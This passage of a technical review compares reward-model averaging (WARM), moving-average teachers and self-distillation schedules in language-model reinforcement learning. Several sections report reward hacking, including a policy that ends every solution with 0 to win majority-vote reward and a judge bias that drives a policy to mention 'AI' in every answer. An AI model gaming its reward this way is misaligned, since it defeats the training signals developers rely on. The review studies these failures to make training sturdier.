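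|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.292 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.825 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ramé and colleagues use this model to explain why averaging parameters should make a judge less sensitive to labeling errors. To fit a wrong label, a judge has to memorize something peculiar to that example, such as an unusual phrase, and different training runs tend to memorize different things. Nearly every run learns the features that predict preferences in general. When the scores of six judges are averaged, a feature that 10% of runs learn has one ninth the weight of a feature that 90% learn. When their parameters are averaged instead, it has about one thirty-third the weight.

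This very simplified model assumes that features don't overlap and that a run learns each one completely or not at all. Ramé and colleagues expect the weight to fall further with more layers, to p raised to the number of layers.

They tested the explanation by swapping 25% of the training labels, so that the worse summary counted as the better one. The judge with averaged parameters reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the averaged scores did, by up to about six percentage points. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labeled training pairs. It did about as well or better on new pairs of the same kind, and up to about two points better on summaries from other policies.

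Even the averaged judge had memorized many of the swapped labels. A judge that had memorized nothing and ranked 77% of pairs correctly would agree with a swapped label about 23% of the time. In the main comparison, the judges and their averages agreed with 45% to 49% of the swapped labels. The judges had all trained on the same swapped labels, so averaging could cancel only the memorization that varied between runs.

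### Training policies against the averaged judge

The first test of the averaged judge used best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy writes N summaries of the same post and the judge picks one. The picks differ from the policy's ordinary output by a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.9 for N = 1,000. The averaged judge's picks beat random ones up to 92.5% of the time, and no other judge's picks beat those of the six-judge average.

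Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, to divergences of several hundred. The researchers measured quality with a control reward, which is the score from a larger, separately pre-trained reward model that was right on 80.1% of the test pairs. They also had PaLM-L, the large language model that had labeled the training data, compare summaries directly.

The control reward rose at first and later fell. Averaging more judges, up to six, raised the peak and delayed the fall. Averaging ten delayed the fall further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect the last four judges, which were the least accurate because judges were added in order of accuracy. Another possible reason, based on the formula for a finite number of judges, is that going from six judges to ten reduces the weight only from 0.025 to 0.019 for a feature that 10% of runs learn.

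After 3,500 steps against the six-judge average, the policy beat its starting point in 99.8% of comparisons. It also beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single judge in 79.4% of comparisons. PaLM-L provided both the training labels and the final verdicts, so any preference it has that people don't share would have influenced both.

The averaged judge also did better when measured by the control reward. It did better again in a best-of-N experiment in which the control model both labeled the training data and measured the result, as in the simulation by Gao and colleagues. There is less evidence that averaging parameters beats averaging scores. To save computation, the researchers averaged the scores of only two judges in these tests. When both methods used two judges, averaging the parameters still gave the higher control reward.

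The averaged judge worked best with a weaker KL penalty on the policy than the single judge did. With the averaged judge, the policy could move further from its starting point before its quality fell, so a strong penalty prevented more potential improvement.

### Parallel runs and successive versions

WARM averages the weights of judges from parallel runs, rather than averaging over time as an EMA does. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging over time, by combining checkpoints (saved versions of a judge) from steps 8,000 and 10,000 of a single run. This takes less compute because it needs only one run, but the result was less accurate than an average of separate runs.

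They attribute this to a tradeoff between accuracy and diversity. Late checkpoints are accurate but make nearly the same errors, so averaging them cancels little. Early checkpoints make more varied errors but are less accurate. If k judges have errors of equal variance, and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, the average retains a share

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

of the variance. As an illustration, two separate runs with ρ = 0.5 leave 75% of it, and two late checkpoints with ρ = 0.9 leave 95%. Replacing one of the late checkpoints with an early one might reduce the correlation to 0.7 but raise that checkpoint's error variance by half. The average would then have about 5% more variance than the late checkpoint alone.

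This result does not rule out using a moving average for a judge that learns during policy training. The WARM judges learned from a fixed dataset, and the checkpoint test measured accuracy without training a policy. An online judge also makes brief errors that an EMA can reduce, since they change from batch to batch. However, the checkpoint test suggests that an EMA of one judge is a poor substitute for several independent training runs if the goal is a more accurate judge.

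### Later comparisons on chat models

Google has since used the method to train Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback among the sources of reward, along with the results of running code and the known answers to math problems. This shows that the method is practical for a large developer, but not how much it contributed.

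Two papers compare WARM with other judges on chat models, mainly to test their own new methods. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the total size of a language model's internal signals drops in its last layer. Unusually large drops accompanied reward hacking, so the paper's method penalizes changes in the size of the drop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tests InfoRM, a judge that learns to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences.

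In both papers, GPT-4 compared answers from the new method's policy with answers from policies trained against other judges. The table gives the new method's win rate for one language model, Llama3-8B, on three prompt sets that both papers used. A lower win rate means a stronger opponent.

| Judge that trained the opponent | Energy-loss method: helpfulness, harmlessness, AlpacaFarm | InfoRM: helpfulness, harmlessness, AlpacaFarm |
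|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 76%, 78%, 68% | 41%, 69%, 47% |
| Mean score of several judges | 64%, 66%, 57% | 37%, 53%, 40% |
| WARM | 56%, 57%, 53% | 47%, 56%, 53% |

In the first comparison, WARM was the strongest of the three judges on every set of prompts. In the second, the mean score was stronger than WARM on all three sets, and WARM beat the single judge only on harmlessness. Both comparisons used the same model and prompts, so those choices don't easily explain the disagreement. Details of training probably matter, and the choice of reference policy could too, because two policies can rank differently when measured against different references.

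*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also covers three other language models and a fourth set of prompts. Across all 16 combinations of model and prompt set, InfoRM's policy won an average of 65% of comparisons against policies trained with a single judge, 57% against WARM and 46% against the mean score. WARM was a stronger opponent than the single judge in 13 combinations, but weaker than the mean score in all 16. WARM usually improved on a single judge, but the advantage over score averaging that it showed in summarization did not carry over to these chat experiments.

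A KL penalty on the policy sometimes helped more than averaging the judges' weights, as WARM does. On the two sets of safety prompts, policies trained with InfoRM won only 24% to 40% of comparisons against policies trained with a single judge and a KL penalty, but 56% to 66% against policies trained with WARM. On helpfulness prompts, WARM did better against InfoRM than the KL penalty did for all four language models.

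Miao and colleagues also looked for hacked answers directly, using a detector based on unusual internal representations. Training with WARM led to fewer hacked answers than training with a single judge, but did not eliminate them.

### A bias that all the judges share

Averaging cannot remove an error that every judge makes. Ramé and colleagues warn that if each judge relies mainly on the length of a summary, the average will probably do so too. In the table of feature weights, a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight no matter how many judges we average. Useful features that only some runs learn lose weight, so a shared bias can gain importance relative to them.

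In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested WARM against such a bias. They trained a language model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either helpful, safe answers that kept mentioning AI or poor answers that did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by quality. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. The figures were similar with human labelers, at 36% and 1%.

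The labels were correct because the preferred answers were better. But the labels did not indicate why those answers were better, so a judge could learn to reward the word "AI" as well as quality. Reinforcement learning with an ordinary judge raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%, and the share also reached 100% with WARM.

Two other methods limited the bias more. InfoRM peaked at 59%, and RRM, which adds training pairs that combine answers to different prompts, peaked at 67%. But their policies improved less in quality, with win rates of 64% and 70% against the starting policy, compared with more than 90% for WARM. WARM better transmitted what the judges had learned from the labels, including the preferences for quality and for the keyword.

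Hahm and colleagues then measured the keyword preference separately. They wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 new prompts. The answers in each pair had similar content, but only one mentioned AI often. The single judge preferred the answer with the keyword in 76.9% of pairs, and WARM did so in 96.8%.

The average score gap between the two answers was almost the same, 0.61 for the single judge and 0.64 for WARM. But WARM's scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.97 instead of 1.68. Divided by these standard deviations, the gap was 0.36 for the single judge and 0.66 for WARM. We would expect this if averaging removed variation that differed between the judges and kept the preference they shared. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation fell from about 0.83 for the single judge to 0.35 for WARM, so far fewer pairs went against the bias by chance.

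The experiment does not show that WARM caused the bias to spread. The policy's best answers mentioned AI, so best-of-N sampling selected more of these answers even with four outside judges that gave lower scores to answers with the keyword in matched pairs. The researchers also deliberately built the link between quality and keyword, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. However, when they mixed pairs with this pattern into an ordinary preference dataset, a 5% share was enough for best-of-N sampling with a standard judge to amplify the bias.

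In the WARM experiment with 25% wrong labels, the errors had no consistent direction, so different runs could memorize them in different ways. The 5% of keyword pairs, however, all pointed the same way, and a judge could fit them with one simple rule. For averaging, the consistency of the errors can therefore matter more than their number.

Collecting new labels worked better against the keyword bias than averaging did. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and trained a new judge on the old and new pairs together. As the policy came to mention AI in nearly every answer, most new pairs had the keyword in both answers, so their labels carried no information about it. The share of pairs in which only the preferred answer mentioned AI fell from 41% in the first round to 17% in the fifth. The fifth judge amplified the bias much less,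 but quality also improved more slowly.

Judges that learn alongside a policy would face the same limit if developers trained several and averaged them. Each judge might react differently to a particular batch, and averaging would cancel much of that variation. But if they all learned from the same policy outputs and pseudo-labels, they would tend to drift in the same direction. With an error correlation of 0.8, averaging even an unlimited number of judges would leave 80% of a single judge's error variance.

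Adding judges helps more if their training data differs. Ramé and colleagues suggest combining judges trained on separate datasets, for instance from different groups of labelers. Averaging could then reduce a bias specific to one group, since only some of the judges would have it, but a preference common to all the groups would remain.

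## Language models rewarded by a moving average of themselves

Some training methods have no separate judge; the policy answers each question several times, and a vote among its answers determines the reward. Every update to the policy also changes the judge, so errors can reinforce themselves quickly. One remedy is to take the votes from a slowly changing exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy. Several research groups have tried this since 2025, and their training runs test an EMA judge more directly than the simulations or the averaged reward models do.

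### Rewarding agreement with the majority

In mathematics, ordinary reinforcement learning compares the policy's final answer with a known solution. Majority voting replaces the known solution with a pseudo-label, the answer that the policy gives most often, so it needs questions but no labels. If five of eight answers to a question are 142, those five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the five then have a training signal of +0.77 each and the three have −1.29 each.

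*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes two early versions from 2025, TTRL and SRT. TTRL trains on the test questions without their answers. SRT updates its pseudo-labels during training, and its developers reported gains followed by collapse in longer runs.

Voting helps when the most common answer is usually right. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, calculate what happens on a single question. Let p be the probability that the policy answers correctly, and treat all wrong answers as one. If the policy gives an odd number K of independent answers and C of them are right, p changes at the rate

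η p(1 − p) × the mean of [± √(C(K − C)) / K]

where η is the learning rate and the sign is plus if most of the answers are right and minus otherwise. For three answers this simplifies to √2 η p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A policy that is right 60% of the time therefore moves toward always being right, and one that is right 40% of the time moves toward always being wrong. Real wrong answers are often scattered, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, but there is still a tipping point.

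This agrees with a broader comparison in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which tested rewards based on voting and on the model's own confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. According to the paper's analysis, such rewards concentrate probability on the answers the model was already most likely to give. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the model's initial knowledge, not on engineering choices.

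Collecting more votes reduces sampling noise but does not change which answer the model prefers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training was steadier with 64 answers per question than with 16. But when a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on AIME25, a set of difficult competition problems, nearly all its pseudo-labels were wrong. The share of answers that agreed with the majority rose to almost 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

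A policy can also find one wrong answer that earns reward on every question. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a policy that correctly simplifies a fraction to 142 and then gives 0 as its final answer. If it ends every solution with 0, its answers always agree. When all eight answers earn the same reward, subtracting the mean leaves no training signal to correct the policy.

In their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, this kind of collapse reduced accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 73.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code, fell only from 53.0% to 52.8%. The policy had apparently kept much of its reasoning ability but learned to write a wrong number in the answer box.

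### A teacher with all the votes

Image researchers had already trained networks against moving averages of themselves. In Mean Teacher (2017), Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola averaged a network's past parameters to make a slow copy of it, which produced targets for unlabeled images. MoCo (2020) used a slow copy to keep a large store of image representations consistent. BYOL (2020) trained a network to predict the slow copy's representation of a different view of the same image. In this literature, the slow copy is called the teacher and the network in training is called the student.

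BYOL starts with random parameters, so its teacher has to improve before the student can learn much from it. A pretrained language model can already solve many problems, so a frozen teacher is a serious alternative to a moving one.

Zhang and colleagues cite BYOL as an inspiration for their method, Co-rewarding-II. At each training step:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to each question.
2. The program blends a small fraction of the policy's parameters into the teacher.
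3. The teacher writes eight solutions of its own, and their most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Each of the policy's solutions earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO updates the policy, while the teacher changes only through the averaging.

The teacher is the target judge, and the policy takes the place of the online judge. The teacher is also the reference model for the KL penalty, and the program would have to keep a reference model in memory anyway. The method therefore needs extra computation for the teacher's solutions but no additional model.

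The two-answer calculation shows when such a teacher can prevent a failure instead of postponing it. Suppose that training on other questions temporarily lowers the policy's chance of a correct answer to 40%, while the teacher, which changes more slowly, is still right 70% of the time. The majority of three teacher votes is then right 78% of the time, so the policy tends to recover. If the votes came from the policy instead, it would tend to get worse.

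But if the teacher and the policy both start at 40%, the teacher's majority answer is right only 35% of the time. The policy then moves toward the wrong answer, and the teacher follows. A teacher also can't correct a policy that already gives the same wrong answer every time, because all eight answers earn 0 and GRPO again has no differences to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Co-rewarding-I, which has no separate teacher. The policy's votes on a paraphrased question provide the pseudo-label for the original question, and vice versa. This version was stable when trained on MATH, which has 7,500 problems, but collapsed on DAPO-14k, which has about 14,100. The version with a moving-average teacher was stable on both. The paraphrases in DAPO-14k differed less from the original questions, which may explain why they protected less against collapse.

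### How much of the starting model remains

The share that the teacher keeps at each update rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the mixing rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. In a run of K steps, the mixing rate at step k is

α(k) = 0.0001 + 0.00495 [1 + cos(πk/K)]

The formula in *Co-rewarding* differs slightly and ends at a mixing rate of exactly 0, but this changes the results below by only about a percentage point for the longest runs. The starting model's share of the final teacher is the product of 1 − α(k) over all K steps, where α(k) is the mixing rate at step k. The average mixing rate is about 0.005, so this product is close to e^(−0.005K).

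| Training questions | Training steps | Starting model's share of the final teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS | 100 to 130 | 61% to 52% |
| MATH | 170 to 220 | 42% to 33% |
| DAPO-14k | 300 to 330 | 22% to 19% |

These figures assume one teacher update per training step. With a constant mixing rate of 0.01, 3.6% of the starting model would remain in the teacher after 330 steps.

In a 330-step run, another 54% of the final teacher comes from the policy's first 165 steps and 27% from the last 165. The last quarter of the run contributes less than 5%. At the end of the run, the teacher's contents are about 220 steps old on average, so it behaves much like a judge that learns early and then stays fixed. Chen and Pan's image generator also did better with this kind of judge than with one that was always frozen or always moving.

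The runs are too short to show whether averaging limits long-term drift. At the final mixing rate of 0.0001, the lag would settle at 9,999 steps, about 30 times the length of the longest run.

### The cost of a frozen teacher

Zhang and colleagues compared the moving teacher with majority voting, training on known answers, and a fixed teacher. The table shows accuracy averaged over four mathematics tests: MATH500, GSM8K (school word problems), and the AMC and AIME24 competitions.

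| Model and training questions | Before training | Majority vote | Frozen teacher | Moving teacher | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 31.2% | 58.6% | 58.5% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 29.8% | 38.8% | 39.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | 31.2% | 57.9% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k | 29.8% | 35.0% | 36.9% | 39.0% | 40.7% |

Freezing the teacher lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points. The largest drop was with Qwen3-8B on DAPO-14k, where GSM8K accuracy fell from 94.0% to 88.4% and MATH500 accuracy from 80.6% to 78.0%. The tests also covered coding, instruction following and general knowledge. Across all eight tests and four settings, the moving teacher did better than the frozen one in 29 of 32 comparisons and tied in one.

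The majority-vote column makes majority voting look safer than it was. For a third model, Qwen3-4B, the main results on DAPO-14k match the scores that the researchers list as pre-collapse. If the same is true of the other models, the table compares the teachers with a version of majority voting that was stopped before it collapsed. Against that version, a frozen teacher had little or no advantage in accuracy with Qwen3-8B, and its benefit is that its labels can't drift.

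The accuracy of the pseudo-labels explains why updating the teacher helped. With Qwen3-4B on DAPO-14k, about 25% of the frozen teacher's labels were correct throughout the run, while the moving teacher's labels became steadily more accurate as the policy improved. The accuracy of majority-vote labels rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. The two-answer calculation can't reproduce the moving teacher's gains because it treats each question separately, whereas training on one question can improve a model's answers to another.

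This is the clearest measurement so far of how much accuracy is lost by keeping a judge fixed, but the published table gives only one result for each method, with no spread across training runs. The difference is about five standard errors on GSM8K but only about one on MATH500, counting only the error due to the choice of test problems. GSM8K scores may also partly reflect formatting. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 72.4% of MATH500 problems but only 27.8% of the easier GSM8K problems, so much of its later gain on GSM8K probably came from presenting answers in the expected form.

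Freezing the teacher presumably also froze the reference for the KL penalty, since the same model is used for both. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that a moving average is highly effective as a reference even when it gives no reward. But the penalty in Co-rewarding-II was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so freezing the reference may have had little effect. A run with a frozen teacher and a moving-average reference would separate the two effects.

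The moving teacher can lead to lower accuracy than majority voting when collapse is unlikely. Training on small datasets avoids collapse, as He and colleagues found, and Zhang and colleagues trained two models directly on the 83 AMC questions without showing them the answers. Majority voting reached an average accuracy of 44.4% with Qwen2.5-7B and 51.4% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.6% and 49.3% for the moving teacher. However, the policies trained with the moving teacher kept more variety. In 64 attempts per question, they solved 88.0% and 91.6% of the questions at least once, compared with 85.5% for both models under majority voting.

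### A teacher with a quarter of the votes

The moving average can make a difference with only some of the votes. In *M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the policy provides three quarters of the answers in each vote and its moving average provides the rest. With the usual 32 answers per question, that is 24 from the policy and 8 from the average. Only the policy's answers are rewarded and used to train it.

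If the policy chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and all eight of the average's votes are right, the right answer wins as long as

24p + 8 > 24(1 − p)

so p has to exceed one third instead of one half. If only 70% of the average's votes are right, the threshold is 43%. The average therefore provides some resistance to a sudden change, but a policy that moves far enough can outvote it.

Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MATH without its answers and compared M-GRPO with SRT, the earlier majority-vote method. They also tested a filter that removes unusually confident (low-entropy) solutions from the vote and from training. For each question, it discards solutions with entropy below Q₁ − 0.75(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of entropy among that question's solutions. The share removed can therefore vary between questions.

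| Method and checkpoint | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRT, best | 79.2% | 12.5% | 11.7% | 35.0% |
| SRT, final | 47.5% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 25.9% |
| M-GRPO, final | 79.7% | 12.5% | 13.3% | 37.7% |
| M-GRPO with filter, final | 79.75% | 14.6% | 14.2% | 35.5% |

The third row of this table is almost certainly M-GRPO without the filter, although the published version labels it as a second final result for SRT. Only that row produces the 7.43-point gain on a coding test that the paper's text reports. The text also reports that M-GRPO scored 40.09% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but this number is in none of the tables. The description in the public code repository, Waiakea's *M-GRPO*, has no results table that would resolve the difference.

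Without the filter, the model kept nearly all of its 32-point advantage over SRT's final checkpoint on MATH500. Adding the filter raised accuracy by 0.05 points on MATH500 and by 2.1 points on AIME24 (five more correct answers out of 240), but lowered it by 2.2 points on GPQA. The moving average was therefore enough to avoid the collapse in this experiment. No run used only the filter, so filtering alone might also have been enough.

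M-GRPO's accuracy was close to that of SRT's best checkpoint, so its main benefit was avoiding the need for labeled data to find that checkpoint. M-GRPO may also need fewer answers per question. It used 32 by default, while the best SRT results in the table match a run with 64. With 32 answers, SRT peaked at 74.1% on MATH500. But its peak with 128 answers was 76.2%, lower than with 64, so more answers did not consistently help SRT, and some of these differences may be chance.

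Bai and colleagues do not state how long their runs lasted, and they mention a mixing rate of 0.01 only as an example. At eight questions per step, one pass through MATH would take about 940 steps, after which a teacher with that mixing rate would contain less than 0.01% of the starting model. If the runs lasted that long, they are a stronger test of continued averaging than those in *Co-rewarding*. Bai and colleagues also used a third of the learning rate used in *Co-rewarding*, which slows both the policy and the teacher.

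### Tests by other groups

An independent comparison found a much smaller benefit. In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four models on DAPO-14k and tested them on eight benchmarks. Qwen3-4B averaged 27.1 with the moving teacher and 27.0 with plain majority voting. The corresponding averages were 34.9 and 34.5 for Qwen3-8B, and 24.2 and 23.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 18.4 with both methods.

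These runs lasted only one pass through the questions, about 210 steps. The researchers chose the best checkpoint of each run using 500 labeled problems, so if majority voting collapsed late in a run, they would report its score from before the collapse. The comparison therefore shows that a moving teacher adds little to peak accuracy, but not how much it protects a run that nobody checks against labels.

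The moving teacher's advantage for Qwen3-8B was 1.1 to 1.5 points with other training sets or reinforcement-learning methods. The teacher did not make results more repeatable. Over five training seeds, the average standard deviation was 0.76 points with the teacher and 0.69 with majority voting.

Wang and colleagues obtained larger gains by reducing the randomness in each vote. They generated 32 answers per question, calculated each answer's reward in many different groups of 16, and averaged the training signals. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score to 37.1 with majority voting and 38.0 with the moving teacher. The two methods address different errors, since regrouping reduces the randomness from any particular sample while the teacher resists rapid changes in the policy.

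Neither method adds information from outside the model. Yang and colleagues make this objection to moving-average teachers and instead train two or more models that vote on each other's labels. Models from different families shared fewer errors before training and kept disagreeing on more questions as training went on. In their experiments, majority voting within one model collapsed, while the accuracy of labels from a different model stayed stable. Their method beat the strongest label-free alternatives by 0.8% to 2.0% across seven benchmarks, but it requires training several models, whereas a moving average requires only one.

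The starting model also limits what any of these methods can achieve. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models learned from self-generated rewards in mathematics and science but not on graph problems, while Llama models did not generalize in any of the three areas. The researchers attribute this to differences in pretraining. The Llama model in *Co-rewarding* did improve in mathematics, so the result does not apply to every Llama model or training setup. Still, success with Qwen on mathematics is weak evidence about other subjects.

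### Judging answers that cannot be put to a vote

Majority voting requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but not for essays. He and colleagues note that many general tasks lack suitable rules for comparing answers. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, also consider voting unsuitable or inapplicable for open-ended instructions. They reward an answer based on the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to it.

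A copy of the policy can also grade the answers. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the initial policy for open-ended tasks. In the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, letting the current policy evaluate its own answers did not noticeably worsen the results, although the policy could still learn to fool the evaluator. Neither paper tests whether a moving average would work better than both the frozen copy and the current policy.

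*Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (Ji, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to caption images and uses a moving average of that policy to compute the reward. The policy writes 16 captions for each image. The averaged model is given the image, some reference captions and four of the policy's captions, and it writes a list of weighted criteria. It then checks each caption against every criterion. The caption's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For example, a caption that meets criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 1 earns 5/6.

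The captioner, the criteria writer and the grader all started from one model, which had learned the three tasks from 20,000 examples generated by GPT-5.5. Reinforcement learning then trained only the captioning. The mixing rate for the moving average was 0.01. Another language model compared the final captions with those of the original Qwen3-VL-8B, and the table gives average win rates on two sets of images.

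| Model that writes the criteria | Model that grades | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 66.6% |
| Moving average | Frozen | 69.1% |
| Frozen | Moving average | 65.8% |
| Moving average | Moving average | 72.1% |

Replacing both frozen models with the moving average raised the win rate by 5.5 points and did better than copying the policy at every step, which gave 68.7%. But updating only the grader did not help. The criteria may have to change before a better grader is useful, or the two roles may work best when they interpret the criteria the same way. The reference captions and the image supply outside evidence that a majority vote lacks, so the experiment doesn't show that a moving average would be stable without them.

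After 600 steps at a mixing rate of 0.01, the original evaluator's parameters make up only 0.24% of the average, and the rest comes from a policy that reinforcement learning trained only to write captions. The averaging worked when one model had learned all three tasks beforehand. When Ji and colleagues started with a separately trained model for each role, the same averaging lowered the win rate from 69.2% to 63.4%, probably because it gradually replaced a specialized evaluator with a model that had learned only to write captions.

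## Copying, averaging or waiting: update schedules compared

The experiments with moving-average judges compared them mainly with frozen judges and the policy's own votes, and left out periodic copying, the method originally used in deep Q-learning. Guo and colleagues compared all of these schedules in self-distillation, where a language model learns from an older version of itself. Periodic copying gave the best result after 100 training steps, but by step 300 it had reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

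### How a model can teach itself

The teacher in self-distillation is a copy of the student that also receives extra information. In the basic loop described by Robert and Qader (2026) in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, the student writes an answer to a problem. At each position in that answer, the teacher calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the problem, the answer so far and the extra information. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. For example, if the student gave "acid" a probability of 30% and the teacher, which is given a correct solution, gives it 80%, the update raises the student's probability.

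In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the student answers each question four times, and a program checks each answer against the known one. When the teacher reads an attempt, it also receives a different attempt that was correct. If no other attempt was correct, it receives any feedback from the environment instead. An attempt with neither produces no training signal.

The teacher resembles a target judge because it determines what the student learns and its parameters come from earlier versions of the student. But it gives target probabilities for every token instead of a score for the whole answer, and the extra information keeps bringing known answers into the loop. The loop gets plenty of this outside evidence while the student does well, but almost none after a collapse. If the student answers a question correctly 75% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the other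 three attempts is correct, but at 1% accuracy that chance is 3%.

### One hundred steps of chemistry questions

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,890 chemistry questions with four options each. They tested it on 210 other questions, sampling 16 answers to each. The table shows most of the schedules they tried, with the lag calculated as before.

| Teacher update | Lag | Accuracy after 100 steps | Entropy at step 100 |
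|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every 2 steps | 0.5 steps | 22.5% | 5.2 |
| Copy every 3 steps | 1 step | 67.3% | 3.7 |
| Copy every 8 steps | 3.5 steps | 59.6% | 2.6 |
| Copy every 10 steps | 4.5 steps | 66.9% | 0.8 |
| EMA, α = 0.1 | 9 steps | 64.5% | 2.2 |
| Copy every 20 steps | 9.5 steps | 62.9% | 0.7 |
| EMA, α = 0.04 | 24 steps | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Copy every 50 steps | 24.5 steps | 75.5% | 0.4 |
| Never | Grows throughout | 69.7% | 0.2 |

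When the teacher copied the student at every step, responses passed 8,000 tokens by step 10, and the researchers stopped the run at step 16. Copying every second step left the model's accuracy slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The best schedule copied every 50 steps. Guo and colleagues call the time between copies an isolation period, because the student cannot affect the teacher during it. They argue that training is stable because of this complete freezing, rather than the teacher's age. Their main evidence is that the EMA at α = 0.04 has nearly the same lag but scored 4.2 points lower and had much higher entropy.

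The rest of the table supports this less clearly. Copying every 20 steps and an EMA with α = 0.1 also have nearly equal lags, and there the EMA scored 1.6 points higher, although its entropy was again higher. Every copying interval from 3 to 20 steps scored below a teacher that was never updated. The winning schedule, copying every 50 steps, was in effect a single update halfway through the 100-step run, since the copy at step 100 came too late to affect training.

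### Freezing or age

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, using a similar method to train a model on mathematics. One teacher was an EMA with α = 0.05. Another stayed frozen for ten steps and then averaged in the student's parameters with a weight of 40%, the total weight the EMA gives them over ten steps. Both teachers lag the student by about 19 steps. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 67.4% before training, 65.3% after training with the EMA, 71.8% with the teacher that paused, 72.9% with a teacher replaced by a full copy of the student every ten steps, and 71.9% with a frozen teacher. Pausing avoided nearly all the loss from continuous averaging, but even the best update schedule beat the frozen teacher by only about one point.

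In the earlier loop of padding and judge, freezing the target slows the feedback more than an average of the same age does, but it also slows recovery. With a policy speed of 0.1 and a gain of 1.5, padding doubles about every 53 steps under an EMA with α = 0.04. If the target instead copies every 50 steps, padding doubles about every 86 steps, because none of the new growth reaches the target before the next copy. At a gain of 0.5, where the loop corrects itself, an error halves every 43 steps with the EMA and every 50 with copying.

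In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite of the chemistry results. They also trained Qwen3-8B, but on competition mathematics. Their teacher saw a written solution to each problem, and the student also trained on shorter versions of its own answers that were still correct. The table gives the best accuracy each run reached on 120 competition problems within 200 steps.

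| Teacher update | Lag | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every step | 0 steps | 66.0% |
| EMA, α = 0.7 | 0.4 steps | 65.4% |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 1 step | 64.5% |
| EMA, α = 0.3 | 2.3 steps | 65.0% |
| Copy every 10 steps | 4.5 steps | 63.5% |
| Copy every 20 steps | 9.5 steps | 63.3% |
| Copy every 30 steps | 14.5 steps | 60.0% |
| Never | Grows throughout | 41.0% |

Accuracy falls almost steadily as the teacher gets older, and long isolation periods bring no visible benefit. Each schedule had only one run, so differences of a point or two among the teachers that update faster could easily be noise, but the 25-point loss from freezing the teacher is far too large to be.

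Much of the conflict is probably due to differences in what the model had to learn. Training raised the share of problems it solved from 19.5% to 66.0% and its average answer length from 3,900 to 17,600 tokens. The untrained model already scored 62.1% in its built-in thinking mode, which reasons at similar length, so training mostly taught it to use a skill it had, and a fast teacher reinforced each step toward longer reasoning. In the chemistry runs, responses were also longer with a fast teacher, but the extra length ruined the answers. The loss may matter too. The chemistry experiments used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two. When Yin and colleagues tried this loss, accuracy stayed at 18.0%.

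Copying at every step was not safe in their setup either. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, peaked at 26.9% at step 50 and fell to 1.5% by step 200, when its responses were nearly as long as the 32,000-token limit allowed. They did not try updating the teacher more slowly for this model, so it is unclear whether that would have helped.

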